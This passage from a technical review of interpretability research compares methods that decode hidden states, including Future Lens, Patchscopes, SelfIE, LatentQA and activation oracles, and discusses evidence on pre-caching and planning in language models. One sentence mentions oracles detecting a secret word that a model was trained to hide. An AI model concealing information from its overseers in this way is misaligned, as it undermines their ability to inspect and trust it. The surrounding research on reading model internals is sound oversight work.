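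Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the two models give different answers, and checking whether the verbalizer's output changes when it receives the other model's states. One could do this for Future Lens by editing a copy of GPT-J-6B so that it places Madison Square Garden in Boston. The state at "in" would come from the original model, and the target run would use the edited copy. If the target run produced "New", the state probably already contained the result of the lookup. If it produced "Boston", the lookup probably happened after the transplant. The test works at $N=0$, so it needs no appended tokens.

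### Controls for a new experiment

The following controls would separate most of the possible sources of accuracy:

| Control | What changes | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| No state | The prompt's own state stays in place, and the prompt is retrained | How far the appended tokens, frozen weights and prompt get without the state |
| Mean state | The average of many source states replaces the real one | The same, but with a vector of a more familiar kind |
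| Shuffled states | The state comes from a different text, with the appended tokens unchanged | Whether the prediction depends on the particular state |
| Linear decoders with appended tokens | The linear decoders also receive the earlier tokens | How much of the soft prompt's lead remains in a fair comparison |
| No appended tokens | Uninformative vectors replace the earlier tokens | What the decoder can recover from the state alone |

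Replacing the hidden state with a vector of zeros could lower accuracy because the vector is unlike the model's usual inputs and disrupts it, even if the missing information didn't matter. The mean of real states is a useful replacement because it contains little about any particular text but is closer to what the layers normally receive. It still isn't a typical state, since averaging removes much of the variation between texts.

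Shuffled states are real states, but they can mislead the decoder, so accuracy could fall below that of the no-state control. This makes them less suitable for measuring how much the correct state contributes, but better for showing that the state influences the prediction, especially if the two texts share the same next token. For example, GPT-J-6B might continue "Newark is located in" with "New Jersey". One could transplant the state from this text into a target run with "New" appended and compare the result with that for Madison Square Garden. Both runs would have the same prompt and appended token, so if the top token changed from "York" to "Jersey", only the hidden state could have caused the change.

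## Future Lens among the Patchscopes

Most of these controls would suit any method that reads a hidden state by transplanting it. The Patchscopes framework of Ghandeharioun and colleagues covers a family of such methods, including the logit lens, the tuned lens and Future Lens. Their experiments support some of the assumptions behind Future Lens but don't test it directly.

### The source and the target

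Nine choices define a Patchscope. Four of them pick out the hidden state to read: the source text, the position $i$, the model and the layer $l$. The other five determine what happens to it: the target prompt, the position $i^*$ and layer $l^*$ where it goes, the model that runs the prompt, and a mapping $f$ that can change the vector on the way. The transplant is then

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\,l^*}\leftarrow f(h_i^{\,l})$$

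where the bar marks a state of the target run. In the running example, the source choices are "Madison Square Garden is located in", position 6, GPT-J-6B and layer 14. The target choices are "Tell me something about", position 4, layer 14, GPT-J-6B again and the identity mapping, which leaves the vector unchanged.

The logit lens in effect transplants a middle-layer state into the last layer, where no attention follows, so the target prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens does the same after applying a trained mapping. The table lists the choices for these two methods, Future Lens, and the token-identity Patchscope, a readout that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduce. All four use the same model for both runs.

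| Readout | Target prompt | Mapping | Target layer | Trained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No effect | Identity | Last | None |
| Tuned lens | No effect | Matrix plus vector | Last | The mapping |
| Future Lens, fixed prompt | Generic phrase | Identity | Same as source | None |
| Future Lens, soft prompt | Ten trained vectors | Identity | Same as source | The prompt |
| Linear decoder to hidden state | No effect | Matrix | Last | The mapping |
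| Token-identity Patchscope | Repeated random tokens | Identity | Same as source | None |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues classify Future Lens slightly differently. In their main text, they describe it as using the same model and layer in both runs, and they quote two of the fixed prompts as examples. A table in their appendix adds the soft prompt as an alternative, but also lists a linear mapping. No version of Future Lens combines a linear mapping with a prompt. Pal and colleagues insert the source state unchanged in equations 8 and 11, and their linear decoders don't use a target prompt. The appendix entry seems to merge the two kinds of method.

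The framework also does not represent the appended tokens separately. At $N=1$, "New" would have to count as part of the target prompt, so the prompt would vary with the source text. Describing the prompt as "fixed or learned" therefore leaves out some of the information the target run receives.

### Next-token decoding in four models

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested how well a hidden state from each layer predicts the model's next token. They compared the two lenses with the token-identity Patchscope, which uses the prompt of repeated random tokens and arrows. The source state goes in at the prompt's last token, where the pattern would continue with an arrow. The source run's next token can therefore rank first only if the transplanted state outweighs the pattern.

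Patchscopes compared an untrained token-identity prompt with the logit lens and the tuned lens on LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J-6B and Pythia 12B, using 2,000 test samples from the Pile. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt beat both lenses in all four models. The gain reached 98% in layers 18 to 22, presumably in relative terms. Every method did badly in the first ten layers, where the tuned lens was slightly ahead and the token-identity prompt did about as well as the logit lens.

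The tuned lens may have been at a disadvantage in this test. Belrose and colleagues trained it to match the model's output distribution, whereas Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted it by linear regression to the final hidden states of 10,000 examples. In GPT-J-6B, each of the 4,096 numbers in the output has 4,097 coefficients to fit, which left fewer than 2.5 examples per coefficient. More data might have improved the mapping. This disadvantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the token-identity prompt can also use all the layers above the transplant, which both lenses skip.

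This result supports the basic idea of Future Lens. The model's own upper layers can often decode a state better than a single matrix can, even without the source text. But the experiment doesn't use Future Lens as a baseline, and it tests only $N=0$. Adding that baseline would have been fairly easy, since Pal and colleagues also use GPT-J-6B, the Pile and both measures. Extending the token-identity prompt to later tokens would be harder, because appending "New" where an arrow should go would break the pattern that makes the prompt work.

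### Attributes of a subject

The experiment with prompts such as "The largest city in x" also compares transplants with trained probes on facts and common sense. Each probe is a logistic regression that predicts the answer from the same hidden state that is transplanted, such as the one for "United States".

The sources were passages from Wikipedia articles, five for each subject. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used GPT-J-6B and kept only facts that the model could produce when the prompt contained the subject's name. This left 12 tasks and 1,453 examples. The untrained transplant was significantly better on six tasks and the probe on one, with no significant difference on the other five. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the seven tasks with a significant difference, averaged over all source layers:

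| Task | Trained probe | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Task for which people use a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Food from a country | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Broader class of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The scoring favours the transplant, which counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. This gives it up to 28 attempts in GPT-J-6B, while the probe gets one. Some of the transplant's successes at naming the phase of a substance could be luck, since only a few answers are possible, but luck can't explain how it names nearly half of the chief executives correctly.

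The probe also had little training data, with fewer than 40 examples in half of the tasks, and it can only give answers that occurred in that data. In a longer list of results, it scores 0% on the capitals of countries, where the transplant scores 61.6%. Each country has its own capital, so the right answer may never have occurred in the probe's training data. The probe's score is therefore weak evidence about whether a linear decoder could find the capital in the state.

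The source text doesn't have to relate to the largest city, so the target run may have retrieved it only in response to the prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' caveat that the later layers can add information therefore applies here too. According to them, the transplant does prevent any further information from the source text from entering the target run.

That guarantee holds in the attribute experiment because the target run generates all its own tokens. In Future Lens's accuracy tests, it holds only at $N=0$, because of the appended tokens.

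### Descriptions of a name, and larger readers

The experiment with "Diana, Princess of Wales" uses transplants to follow a computation from layer to layer. Other names give similar sequences of descriptions, but the steps depend on the model. For "Will Smith", Vicuna 13B's descriptions move from the Smithsonian museum to a rock band to the actor, while Pythia 12B's start with the gun maker Smith & Wesson. An early-layer state at "Smith" evidently reflects little more than that word.

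The source and target models can also differ. Ghandeharioun and colleagues transplanted states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B and obtained better descriptions of both well-known and obscure names than Vicuna 7B produced from its own states. This didn't help much with Pythia, because the smaller model was already better at the task than the larger one.

"Patchscopes" also repeats the next-token test across models, using a trained mapping to convert one model's states into the other's format. Precision@1 reached about 0.7 for the Vicuna pair and 0.8 for the Pythia pair. Inserting the state into early layers of the larger model worked best, perhaps because that leaves the most layers to process it.

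A larger reader makes a correct answer harder to interpret, because it may know things the smaller model doesn't, as the verbalizer did in Li and colleagues' tests with invented people.

### Open questions about a state

Future Lens decodes a fixed number of tokens, and the attribute prompts elicit one fact. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) instead prompts a model to summarize a hidden state. The prompt presents five placeholder tokens as a user's message and begins the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The hidden state replaces the placeholders' states at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. The method involves no training, and the experiments mainly use LLaMA-2-70B-Chat.

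Chen and colleagues noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has described the state. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may contain only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from those words. They therefore give each generated token $t_i$ a relevancy score:

$$P(t_i\mid I,t_{<i},h)-P(t_i\mid I,t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ are the tokens generated so far, and $h$ is the hidden state. The score is how much the transplant increases the token's probability. Pal and colleagues leave out this comparison with the no-state case. Chen and colleagues compute it for each token and use it to shade words in their displays.

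Chen and colleagues also tested SelfIE on descriptions of events in text-based games, using it to identify which of two possible states an object was in. Accuracy was between 60% and 80%, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 examples had similar accuracy. The test concerns text the model has already read, so it provides no evidence about future tokens.

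In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train the decoder model that reads hidden states. LatentQA is their name for the task of answering open-ended questions about those states. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, fine-tunes the decoder's weights on hidden states paired with questions and answers. It is one of the two methods that Li and colleagues tested. Many of the states come from conversations in which a model is told to adopt a persona, and a typical question is about the assistant's tone. Some questions are about replies that the model hasn't written yet, but they concern general qualities rather than particular tokens. Pan and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

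A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), explains why such training can help. A reader that hasn't been fine-tuned receives the state in a setting unlike anything in its training, whereas a fine-tuned reader has been trained on exactly this kind of input. The soft prompt in Future Lens addresses the same problem on a smaller scale, because it adapts the vectors around the state and leaves the weights unchanged. According to the review, it is also uncertain how well the fine-tuned reader generalizes to new cases.

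Results with both kinds of reader have been mixed. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model. The researchers instead used an untrained transplant, inserting one averaged hidden state per scientific document into Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. The prompt "The following is a scientific abstract." brought out some information about the topic, but the signal was weak, and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. The same sensitivity to wording, in a much older model, led Pal and colleagues to train their prompt.

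### Later tokens as training data

The closest recent relatives of Future Lens use the prediction of later tokens to train a general reader of hidden states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's hidden states. For most models they use LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights. At their settings, LoRA trains 524,288 parameters for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, almost 13 times as many as the whole Future Lens soft prompt has.

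The training set has about a million examples. Of these, 64,000 are questions from LatentQA, 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, and 600,000 ask for the tokens before or after a stretch of text. Half of the last group use a single hidden state, and half ask for later tokens rather than earlier ones. If the two choices are independent, about 150,000 examples ask the oracle to continue a text from one state, which is 15 times the number of training texts for the soft prompt. The appendix gives a maximum of 50 tokens to predict, though the main text gives 20. (The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained only on earlier tokens.)

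The targets come from the documents and conversations, whereas Future Lens uses the model's own predictions. An oracle can therefore learn what usually comes next in such texts even where the model would continue differently. Karvonen and colleagues evaluate other abilities, such as finding a secret word that a model has learned to hide, and don't measure how accurately the oracle predicts later tokens. They show that training on token prediction improves most of their results even when the total number of training examples stays the same.

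Li and colleagues found no correct answers when only the source model had been trained on facts about invented people. One evaluation revisits this test with different data and models. The open-weight oracles averaged about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. Despite the differences between the experiments, this suggests that a well-trained reader can recover some facts that only the source model was trained on.

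The oracles also insert states differently. They add the source state $v$ to the placeholder's state $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This happens after the second layer, whatever layer the state came from. Placeholder contamination can therefore come from the first two layers and from what remains of $h$ in the sum. More importantly for Future Lens, the same number of layers remain to process the state, regardless of its source layer.

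Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Building Better Activation Oracles* to compare source layers in Qwen3-8B. Their oracles did best with states from layer 22, at 62% of the model's depth. A shrinking number of reading layers might explain the peak at layer 14 in GPT-J-6B, but it can't explain this one. The result makes it more plausible that middle layers contain more readable information, but it isn't a direct test, because the score covers many kinds of question and the model is different.

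Bauer and colleagues call the token-prediction task "past/future-lens" and are sceptical of it. They warn that the oracle may be learning only surface statistics, even though the training loss improves steadily with more data. One likely reason is that training usually supplies the correct earlier tokens, which help with every prediction after the first, as they do in Future Lens.

They also argue that predicting the next words of a web page requires knowing the earlier text rather than what the model is computing. So they replaced web text with reasoning written by the source model. This raised the average score on their benchmark only from 0.244 to 0.274, where zero is chance. Better questions and answers raised it to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. Some of the benchmark's tasks involve predicting what the model will do, such as whether it is about to revise its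 reasoning, but none requires predicting its exact next words.

Two of their findings bear on how much a single state can provide. When asked to explain why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the final state alone and 2.10 with the last 50. Oracles trained for one narrow task matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, whereas the soft prompt had a large lead over linear decoders in GPT-J-6B. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the contrast fits the suspicion that the appended tokens produced part of that lead.

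*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) makes future text the main training signal. An encoder compresses hidden states from the middle of a passage into a small set of active concepts, and a decoder has to predict the rest of the passage from them. The source model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The decoder's predictions improved throughout training, but without an additional training objective, the quality of the concepts levelled off or declined. Training the decoder to match the source model's own distribution, as Pal and colleagues do with the soft prompt, gave slightly worse results than training it on the actual text.

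| Readout | Trained part | Hidden states it reads | Use of future tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfIE | None | One state, copied to five positions | None in the text-game test |
| LatentQA | The decoder model | States from prompts and conversations | Questions about qualities of later replies |
| Activation Oracles | A copy of the model | One or more states | Part of the training |
| Bauer and colleagues' oracles | A copy of the model | Several positions and layers | Part of the training, on the model's own text |
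| Predictive Concept Decoders | Encoder and decoder | States from a stretch of text | Main training task |

A trained reader can also miss information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in a hidden state and the oracle's ability to put it into words, and studies oracles that fine-tuning has left with blind spots for particular concepts. A failed reading is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, as it is with a fixed prompt. Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders to replace the prediction of past and future tokens as the basic training for such readers. These autoencoders also learn to describe hidden states in words without labelled examples.

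## Whether readable future tokens show planning

If a decoder recovers "York" from the hidden state at "in", one might conclude that GPT-J-6B planned to write "York" before it wrote "New". That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | In the running example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | A decoder can get "York" from the state at "in" | The decoder outputs "York" with the state but not without it |
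| Use | GPT-J-6B relies on this information when it writes "York" | A change to the state in the source run changes "York" |
| Purpose | GPT-J-6B computes the information at "in" for the sake of later tokens | The information disappears if training ignores its effect on later tokens |

Future Lens tests only whether future tokens can be recovered from a hidden state. The transplant intervenes causally on the target run but leaves the source run unchanged. In the source run, GPT-J-6B might write "York" even if the state at "in" contained no information about it, because the position of "New" can attend to "Madison Square Garden".

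Pal and colleagues don't call their result planning. Hanna and Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that decoding a future token is not enough to show planning. Their example is a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, but the task requires no planning.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

GPT-J-6B predicts only the next token at each position, so it isn't obvious why the hidden state at "in" should contain anything about "York". *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) cites Future Lens as one of the findings that need explaining and proposes two explanations.

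One explanation is pre-caching, in which the model computes features at one position that are useless for the next token but help with later ones. For example, a feature at "in" might record how the sentence should continue after the city's name. That feature wouldn't help predict "New", but later positions could attend to it.

The other explanation, breadcrumbs, is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later tokens. For example, GPT-J-6B might retrieve "New York City" as a unit because this is a good way to predict "New". A decoder could then read "York" from the hidden state at "in", even though the model computed nothing there in order to predict "York" later.

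The two explanations differ in which errors trained the feature. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the copy of the weights that the model uses at position $i$. The copies are identical, and their gradients add up to

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ train the computation at each position to predict the next token, and the terms with $j>i$ train it to help predict later tokens. For example, if $i$ is the position of "in" and $j$ is the position of "New", the term strengthens whatever computation at "in" made "York" more likely.

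Myopic training removes all the terms with $j>i$. Later positions can still attend to earlier states, but training treats those states as constants, so no gradient flows back through them. A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. The myopia gap, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of an ordinarily trained model, measures how much pre-caching helps.

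### The myopia gap in three settings

Wu and colleagues first built a task on which pre-caching should clearly help. Each input is a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The sine of the current number is never used at its own position, but it may be used at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine where the number occurs and add up the last ten in the second layer. Without pre-caching, it has to compute ten sines in a single layer. The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

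| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models barely improve on always outputting zero, but the ordinary models do well even at $p=0.01$, where a given sine has about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of never being needed at a later position. Linear probes could also recover the sine of the current number from the first layer's state, where it has no immediate use. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when it helps with the task.

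On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A model whose positions couldn't attend to earlier ones had a loss of 5.33. Attending to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit.

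Another model took its earlier states from the ordinary model and was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Preparing for later tokens evidently lowers the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the look-ahead at this scale.

The gap may look smaller on these short sequences than it would on long documents. In a test on text from books, the myopic model did better at the start of a sequence but fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew.

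When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million sequences from the Pile, the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They call pre-caching non-negligible in the largest model. These models had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how well each one adapted to the new training rule. GPT-J-6B is more than twice as large as the largest of these Pythia models, so pre-caching could matter more there than in GPT-2, but Wu and colleagues didn't test GPT-J-6B.

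### Features that spread from other positions

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful in one place also runs in others. For example, texts containing "Madison Square Garden, New York" could train a model to retrieve the city at "Garden" or soon after it. The model may then do the same in "Madison Square Garden is located in", where the token after "Garden" is "is" and knowing the city doesn't help predict it.

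For any one hidden state, Rofin and colleagues split the training signal into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct and pre-cached parts both flow back through the state, but the direct part comes from the error on the next token and the pre-cached part comes from errors at later positions. The shared part bypasses the state. To separate them, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradients once normally and once with the state treated as a constant. The difference is the gradient that passed through the state.

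For small models, researchers could repeat the whole training run and add up the direct, pre-cached and shared contributions to a feature. One such model, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, represented even the squares that had no effect on the legal next moves, though less accurately than the others. For those squares, the 95% confidence intervals were 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared contribution, 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached contribution and −4.69 to 2.74 for the direct one. A model can therefore represent a feature that has no immediate use without that feature coming mainly from pre-caching.

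Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap for GPT-2, a much larger model, so size alone doesn't determine the gap. The losses aren't strictly comparable because the texts and tokenizers differ. The four-layer models also trained for only 1,000 steps, and part of their gap may disappear with longer training.

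### Look-ahead and pre-caching in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large language model would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues estimated pre-caching from the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They removed one feature at one position after layer 15 and measured how much each later prediction changed. With $d_N$ as the KL divergence between the predictions at offset $N$ with and without the feature $w$, the measure is

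$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{N\ge1}d_N}{d_0}$$

A feature with a high $Q$ mainly affects later tokens, which suggests pre-caching, while one with a low $Q$ mainly affects the next token. Of 16,384 features, 14,565 had a large enough effect to include. Their $Q$ values ranged from 0.002 to 13,710.8, and features for code and text structure were especially common at both extremes.

Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens at offsets up to $N=5$ from Gemma's hidden states, using text from the Pile and the model's frozen output head. These maps closely resemble the hidden-state decoder of Pal and colleagues. If a feature helps a map predict later tokens, its direction should lie close to the directions the map mainly uses. Rofin and colleagues measured this closeness for every feature and correlated it with $Q$.

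The correlation was negative for every offset, whereas it should be positive if pre-caching produced the look-ahead. Features that mainly affect the next token contributed more to predicting later tokens than features that mainly affect later tokens did. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They plot the correlation against the number of directions taken from each map, so no single coefficient summarizes its strength.

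The result applies only to information that a linear map can read. In GPT-J-6B, the soft prompt recovered later tokens much more often than the linear decoders, and it may have used features that a linear map can't. This test would miss any information that the model pre-caches in a form only its later layers can decode. A map trained on average text may also give little weight to features that are rarely active, even if they matter a great deal in code. $Q$ describes the finished model and only approximates the signals that produced a feature during training.

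### Longer horizons in path finding

How far ahead a model's hidden states are informative also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a graph. They used one network to compress all the input's hidden states below the last layer into a single code, and another to compress the last-layer state at each generated token. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

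In the grammar task, this information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. It didn't decline steadily in the path-finding task, where the input listed a graph's edges in random order and the model had to write a path of four or six nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On the four-node paths, the input states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

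Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy path. With ordinary next-token training, the input states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unchosen correct path as with the decoy. On the six-node paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The models therefore seem to represent some alternatives they never output.

The mutual information that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measure is evidence about what can be recovered from all the input states together. They don't treat it as a direct measure of planning, and their experiment doesn't change any states. The result also doesn't require pre-caching. To choose the right first node, the model has to use information about which nodes lead to the goal, so information about later nodes already helps with the next token.

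### Changing the source run

To test whether the model uses a future token that can be decoded from a hidden state, one has to intervene in the original run. One could let GPT-J-6B process "Madison Square Garden is located in", replace the layer-14 state at "in" with the state from "Newark is located in", and let the model continue. If it then wrote "New Jersey", it would be relying on that state for the word after "New". If it still wrote "New York", it would be getting "York" from somewhere else, probably from "Madison Square Garden". One might still decode "York" from the original state with a soft prompt, but the model would not need it there. A transplant into an unrelated prompt can't show this, because it removes the other information the model could use.

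In a well-known 2025 experiment, researchers changed the source run of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

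The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen consider this kind of effect essential to planning, which they define by two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later token causes the model to write that token. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the token. For example, a state at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is" may contain "Austin" and cause the model to write it. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" in any case.

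Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a".

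In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at "is". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases they had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", the more common form. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features must work partly through other features that select the article.

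The result also shows that backward planning differs from pre-caching. The "accountant" feature helps to predict "an", the immediate next token, so the direct training signal could produce the feature. Wu and colleagues count a feature as pre-cached only if it is useless for predicting the next token, so this one doesn't qualify. The evidence for breadcrumbs therefore doesn't rule out planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

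One objection is that the models may treat "an accountant" as a single multi-token word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models behave similarly when they choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the single-word explanation is much less plausible. The objection is harder to answer for "New York City", which is a single name. Even if the state at "in" does cause "York", GPT-J-6B might only be completing a name it had retrieved as a unit.

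### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests, on the same hidden states, whether a future token can be read from the state and whether the model uses it. It studies couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Linear probes predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line from the state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. On ordinary text, similar probes did no better at that distance than a table of token frequencies, but the probes on couplets did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also did clearly better with the state at the line break than with the state at the first word of the new line.

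The intervention replaces states in one couplet with states from another whose first line ends differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright". If the second line then rhymes with "fear", the model relies on the replaced states. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced the states in all layers at one position:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
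|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break. The other two models have readable information about the rhyme there but hardly use it, probably because the line break attends to the last word and takes in information about its sound, while later positions attend to the last word directly. "York" could likewise be readable at "in" even if the model hardly uses that information.

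The high values for the last word are weaker evidence of planning. The state at "fright" has to represent that word, so replacing the state resembles changing the input. The model might still not compute the rhyme until the end of the second line.

In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads cause most of this shift. Replacing only the rhyme information that they carry to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, while replacing the whole state in the best layer changed it in 63%. The experiment used five pairs of couplets, with 20 samples each, so these percentages are imprecise.

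Other studies of open models disagree on how common planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. By their definition, a model that plans both represents a goal and uses it to choose the words that come before it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but that even the large ones don't adapt the rest of the line to it. When they steered the models towards particular words in prose, they did find some forward and backward planning, and more of it in larger models.

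The result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't settle this disagreement, because the test only checks whether the last word rhymes. The result shows that the state at the line break can determine the rhyme, which satisfies the forward condition, but the test doesn't measure whether the model changes the words before the rhyme to prepare for it. *Where's the Plan?* also leaves open whether the model normally uses its own state at the line break, or whether the state has this effect only when transplanted from another run.
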